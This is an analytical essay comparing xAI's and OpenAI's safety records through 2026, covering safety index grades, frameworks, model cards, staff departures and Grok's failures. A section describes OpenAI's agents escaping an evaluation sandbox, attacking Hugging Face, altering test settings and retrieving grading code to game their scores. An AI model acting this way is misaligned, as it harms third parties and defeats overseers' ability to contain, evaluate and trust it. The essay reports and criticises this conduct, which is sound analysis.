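Altman says that no single person or company should hold the technology and that outsiders should be able to check those who build it. In practice, he asks people to trust OpenAI under his management, and OpenAI decides how much access assessors get. He said he would delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", so he apparently thinks private owners will interfere less with safety than public shareholders would. Musk made the same argument for xAI in 2023, before it became part of a publicly traded company.

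The September agreement did not end the fight between Musk and Altman. SpaceXAI is still suing OpenAI over the iPhone. Its claims concern competition, so even complete agreement about the danger of AI would give it no reason to drop them.

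## Has xAI been more cautious than OpenAI?

By nearly every public measure, xAI has been less cautious than OpenAI. It has told outsiders less about its tests and its rules for releasing models, and independent experts grade it far lower. OpenAI, though, is responsible for the most alarming single incident at either company, the break-in at Hugging Face by its own agents in July 2026. Musk has had a free hand at xAI since 2023, so its record is good evidence of how far his fear of AI changes what he does. (The company is now called SpaceXSI, but it was still xAI for most of this period.)

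### The July 2026 grades

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July edition, a panel of seven experts gave OpenAI a C and xAI an F.

The institute's staff first gather evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether employees can safely report concerns. They use public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies. The indicators fall into six domains, and each expert gives letter grades in the domains he or she knows well and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to points on the American school scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the experts' points within each domain, then averages the six domains.

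| Domain | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | C | F |
| Information sharing | B- | D |
| Overall | C (2.28) | F (0.65) |

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D. OpenAI's drop in grade since then is almost meaningless, because its score fell by only 0.03 points and happened to cross a grade boundary. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and its rank fell from fourth of eight companies to seventh of nine.

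Some of that fall may be due to missing information, because xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. The institute had also added an indicator on serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI for the sexual images Grok had made of real people, including minors. The index measures what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company would do badly, and the institute can't verify most of the companies' claims.

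The F is hard to attribute to hostility toward Musk. He gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its pause letter in 2023. One of the seven graders, Stuart Russell, had been Musk's paid expert witness against OpenAI a month before the panel received its evidence. If those ties had any influence, they should have helped xAI.

A C is not a good grade either. No company got higher than a C+, and several reviewers thought OpenAI was "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. The grades use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so they don't reflect xAI's latest safety framework or the Hugging Face break-in. A new edition might show a smaller gap.

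### Safety frameworks

xAI (2026) put its current framework into effect on 30 June. It covers four dangers named in the European Union's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and evaluations before any public release. It will go ahead only if it finds the risks "acceptable", but it doesn't publish the level at which a risk stops being acceptable.

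OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the same four dangers and has separate chapters on outside expert advice and on who is responsible for managing risk. xAI covers governance in a few lines and names no officer or committee with the power to stop a release. The institute's reviewers had made the same complaint about xAI's earlier framework and concluded that its limits were "effectively non-binding".

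xAI used to publish some limits. The history goes back to a draft of February 2025, in which xAI (2025) covered only future models that it had not begun to develop. It promised an updated version within three months but took more than six. In the final version, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model:

1. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test.
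2. It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The first condition is reasonably strict, but the second is very loose, since xAI could still sell a model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases. That is an odd standard for a company whose founder thinks that a truth-seeking AI would be safe and that teaching an AI to lie is very dangerous.

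xAI (2025) kept both numbers in a version written that December to comply with California's new law on frontier AI, and planned to add more. In June 2026 it dropped them. Outsiders can still judge whether Grok seems dangerous, but they can no longer check whether xAI has broken its own rule.

The new framework is better in one respect, its treatment of cyberattacks. In 2025 xAI's main protection against them was training its models to refuse harmful requests. It justified this by citing outside tests that showed the models were less skilled than a human professional. xAI now treats cyberattacks as a core danger and has added dedicated tests, filters and monitoring.

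xAI's language on loss of control has not changed since August 2025. It calls exact scenarios "speculative" and gives the example of an AI that "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". Musk has publicly put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. Lawyers probably chose the company's words, and such scenarios are hard to specify. But a company that took its founder's estimate seriously would presumably have more safeguards against this danger than a few tests for deception and flattery, some trials in sealed-off computers, and monitoring after release.

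OpenAI's rules also have weaknesses. Its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous models, and the company can relax its requirements if competitors are less careful. That second provision makes the race argument part of company policy, so the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for the others.

### Reports on new models

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6 on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026) and published a report on the model the same day. The company described the "primary purpose" of the report, *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), as detailing what the model can do. About 21 pages cover coding, office work, engineering, research and search, and about 12 cover safety. The safety tests include help with hacking and biology, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts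 designed to get around a model's safeguards), child safety, self-harm, honesty and flattery. Five days later the company corrected several results, including those for honesty and self-harm, and publicly listed the corrections.

The institute's reviewers had complained that xAI published no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The August card has a section on this, but xAI listed it among the selling points, under "R&D enablement". The test is much the same whether the developer sees a high score as a benefit or a risk. The score matters for safety only if a high enough result would change what xAI does, and xAI's framework sets no such limit.

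xAI has hardly changed one of its safety tests since Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) both describe reusing Grok 4's refusal test, in which the model receives a single harmful request and a second model judges whether it refused. Reusing the test makes the models comparable, but it misses users who work up to a dangerous request over several messages, although xAI also tests jailbreaks.

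These reports are still an improvement on July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 with no system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' abilities and how it assessed their risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

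Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could see that xAI had not published a card. If Hendrycks was right, xAI already had results and could have published them in a few days. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. xAI was the worst offender, but the industry was generally careless about publishing cards on time. Nolan noted that OpenAI and Google had also released models before their cards were ready.

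The two companies differ more in how they use outside testers. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a varied group of external testers. But OpenAI pays some of them, and some of their tests finished only after its staff had been using the model widely, which is late because an AI can do harm inside the company too. xAI's 2025 frameworks mentioned independent tests of its models' hacking abilities and help from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but its 2026 framework doesn't name any outside tester.

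### Safety staff

The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which is partly another result of the unanswered survey. xAI writes in *Trust & Safety*, on its website, that it is actively hiring safety researchers. But it had just lost Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led both research and safety, according to Nolan (2026) in *X-odus*. Ba left in February 2026, and Nolan counted at least six other researchers among the departures of those weeks.

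Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company punished him for caring about safety. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reported that he sued in California in June 2026. According to *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Kim left in September 2025 and says he had repeatedly warned that Grok might encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. No court has tested his account, and he filed the suit a few days before SpaceX sold shares to the public, when bad publicity would do the most damage.

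OpenAI's record on staffing is also poor. In 2023 it promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later, after both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, so it didn't stop the research altogether, but it had publicly promised much more.

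xAI never made such a promise and has shown little sign of having a team on that scale, so that episode doesn't make OpenAI look worse than xAI. It does suggest that OpenAI puts its products ahead of safety work when the two compete for staff and computers. In 2026 OpenAI also fired three safety employees, one of whom publicly doubted Altman's pledge to outside evaluators.

### Grok's failures

xAI usually explained Grok's worst behaviour quickly. Its explanations mostly concern mistakes that ordinary testing might have caught.

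| Date | What went wrong | Cause given by xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things | Somebody had changed its instructions without authorisation |
| Early July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | A code update made it echo extremist posts on X |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 gave "MechaHitler" as its surname | It had no surname, searched the internet and found the joke |
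| July 2025 | Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before giving its own | It reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for its maker's |
| January 2026 | Grok undressed real people in photographs | Musk said it only did what users asked, and that hostile prompts sometimes got past its safeguards |
| Summer 2026 | Grok's coding tool uploaded users' private files | None found by the programmer who described it |

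The third and fourth explanations come from a statement that Nolan quoted. They are believable but embarrassing, since anyone who had asked Grok 4 for its surname before the launch could have found the problem. To its credit, xAI published its changes to the model's instructions.

The undressing of real people did far more harm. In the Grok 4.1 card of November 2025, xAI wrote that it filtered out requests for child sexual abuse material. Those filters were for a text model, and the scandal two months later involved images, so the card wasn't necessarily false. But the case shows that a company can publish a respectable safety report on one product and still release another that is dangerous. On 1 December 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with his companies. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the company ignored warnings from its staff,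 according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

The coding tool had a simpler fault. Willison explained in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that running it in a folder could send the whole folder to xAI's storage. One user who ran it in a home directory saw it upload a password database, documents, photos and videos. Musk promised to delete all the data, and xAI switched off the feature and published the program's code, which at least lets outsiders look for similar faults.

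### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's worst failure came during a July 2026 test of how well its agents could hack. OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents, but METR, the independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, not to steal the answers. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its research computers, changed settings for the test and retrieved private grading code.

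OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack another company. They did it because breaking in helped them get a good score. This is misalignment, the danger that Altman wrote about in 2015, and it happened at the company he founded partly to prevent it. Grok's failures have hurt more people directly, but in most of them Grok did what a user asked or repeated what it found online. If both systems became more powerful but kept the same faults, Grok would be a terrible product, while OpenAI's swarm might be impossible to stop.

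OpenAI has therefore had the more frightening incident, but xAI's everyday practice is worse. xAI may have avoided a similar break-in because it contains its agents better, or because it hasn't run a hacking test on that scale. Its public documents don't show which. The incident is also a reason to trust good grades less, since OpenAI had the highest mark of nine companies for risk assessment in the same month that its agents escaped.

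### What went into Grok

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's models, meaning trained its own models on their answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Musk first replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," then said that xAI had done it "partly", according to TechRound, which quoted The New York Times. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far.

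Musk added that it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". But validating a model means using another company's AI to check its answers, which is different from distilling, where the model is taught to copy the other AI's answers.

Distillation matters for safety because it helps companies that are behind catch up, which leaves the leader less time to be careful. xAI seems to agree when its own models are at stake. In its framework, it describes distillation as "highly effective in quickly reproducing advanced capabilities" and takes measures against it to prevent the "unauthorized proliferation" of advanced AI. By its own reasoning, xAI had taken part in something that makes AI more dangerous. Musk could answer that everybody does it, which may be true.

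In December 2025, xAI sued over California's training-data law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 as part of a project that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave xAI a score of zero on disclosing which of its users' data went into training.

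xAI has been more forthcoming in Europe. When Grok 4.6 went on sale there, the company published SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), on a form that asks for the amount of text in very broad ranges. The two laws require different things, so xAI can consistently accept one and fight the other. Its lawsuit is also weak evidence about Musk's fear of extinction, because a list of data sources does little to prevent extinction. But the lawsuit is hard to reconcile with his complaint that OpenAI had become closed.

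### From benefit corporation to stock market

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its mission. By that May, xAI had given up its public benefit status, according to Nevada company records that CNBC reported on more than a year later. OpenAI said in April 2025 that xAI was itself a public benefit corporation, but this was no longer true.

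xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX sold its shares to the public that June, as Gizmodo (2026) mentioned when the AI business changed its name a few weeks later. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) describes the business as a Nevada limited liability company. OpenAI moved in the same direction but stopped earlier. It is now a public benefit corporation with a nonprofit that can remove its directors, and those directors must ignore profit when they decide questions of safety.

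Musk's answer is that xAI never took charitable gifts. He told the jury, "It is not okay to steal a charity," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026), and nobody gave xAI money on the understanding that it would remain a charity. This is a good answer to the charge that he did the same thing as Altman, because starting a business is different from turning a charity into one.

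It doesn't answer the point about safety. Musk also testified that the people who build AGI should be free from pressure to make money, and in 2023 he said xAI would be safer because it had no public shareholders. It now has public shareholders, and no nonprofit controls it. If Musk has enough votes to overrule the other shareholders, they can't push him into taking risks, but then one man controls the company, which is the danger he used to warn about.

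### Does he not believe it, or is he afraid of losing?

This evidence doesn't show that Musk's fear of AI is insincere, because fear itself can lead someone in a race to skip precautions.

Suppose Musk thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if xAI builds AGI first and 30 percent if somebody else does, and that xAI has a 25 percent chance of winning. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 25 percent. Suppose also that a month of extra testing would lower the risk if xAI wins from 10 percent to 8, but would cut its chance of winning from 25 percent to 20. The overall risk would rise to 25.6 percent, so given those beliefs, he would be right to skip the tests.

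A precaution that takes one day reduces xAI's chance of winning by about a thirtieth as much as one that takes a month, so it is worth taking even if it only lowers xAI's risk from 10 percent to 9.8. Musk can therefore cite the race as a reason not to spend months on safety, but not as a reason to skip the quick steps. xAI had test results for Grok 4, according to Hendrycks, and didn't publish them for weeks. It didn't answer a questionnaire that five competitors answered. In 2026 it removed two numerical limits from its framework, which can't have saved it much time unless it expected to exceed them.

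The race to AGI is an even weaker explanation for Grok's undressing of real people in images, because undressing people brings nobody closer to AGI. It didn't help business for long, either. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* reported that Grok's downloads peaked at 20 million that January and then fell by more than half.

Another defence is that Musk has a different idea of what makes AI safe. If he thinks a truth-seeking AI will protect humanity, he may consider most safety paperwork irrelevant. But then xAI should have been unusually strict about honesty. Instead, its limit allowed a model to lie in nearly half the cases on an honesty test. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions.

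Disorganisation probably explains a good deal. xAI grew very fast, lost all eleven of Musk's co-founders and, by his own admission, was "not built right". That could account for the late reports and unanswered letters. If so, safety was one of the things people dropped when they were short of time.

Most likely, Musk's fear is real but has little effect on how xAI works. Altman is open to a milder form of the same criticism. He signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to nuclear war, but OpenAI closed the team that was supposed to prevent such a disaster. Unlike xAI, OpenAI has mostly taken the easier precautions, though it has fallen short on the harder ones.

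The lawsuits may provide better evidence. Kim and New Mexico both allege that xAI's managers ignored warnings, and their lawyers can ask for internal messages. The race explanation would look much stronger if managers wrote that they wanted to test a model for longer but OpenAI was about to release one, and weak if they laughed at the danger or never discussed it.

Another test is whether Musk supports rules that bind every developer. A developer who cuts corners only because of competition should welcome a law that stops all of his competitors from doing the same. Musk supported such a law, California's SB 1047, in 2024, and that remains the best evidence that he believes what he says. The most direct test would be whether xAI slowed down once it had a clear lead, but it has never had one.

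### After September 2026

Musk endorsed a slowdown on 12 September, but this seems to have changed little at his company so far. Nine days later it released Grok 4.7, its most capable model yet, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). It had released a speech model only the Friday before. Engineers must have trained Grok 4.7 well before Musk wrote "Dario is right", so the release doesn't prove he was insincere. But he could have delayed it for longer testing.

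Grok 4.7 does have new safeguards. The company says the model set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests, LatchBio for biology and HackerBench for hacking. If so, this is real progress against misuse, the area of safety where xAI has improved most since 2025. The company had to correct Grok 4.6's HackerBench result within five days, so it would be sensible to wait for someone else to repeat the test. An AI that refuses malicious requests can also still pursue goals of its own, as OpenAI's agents did.

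OpenAI has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Musk's company has promised only what all six signatories of the White House accord promised, which includes hiring an external auditor by 31 December. The accord lets Musk choose the auditor and decide how much the auditor sees.
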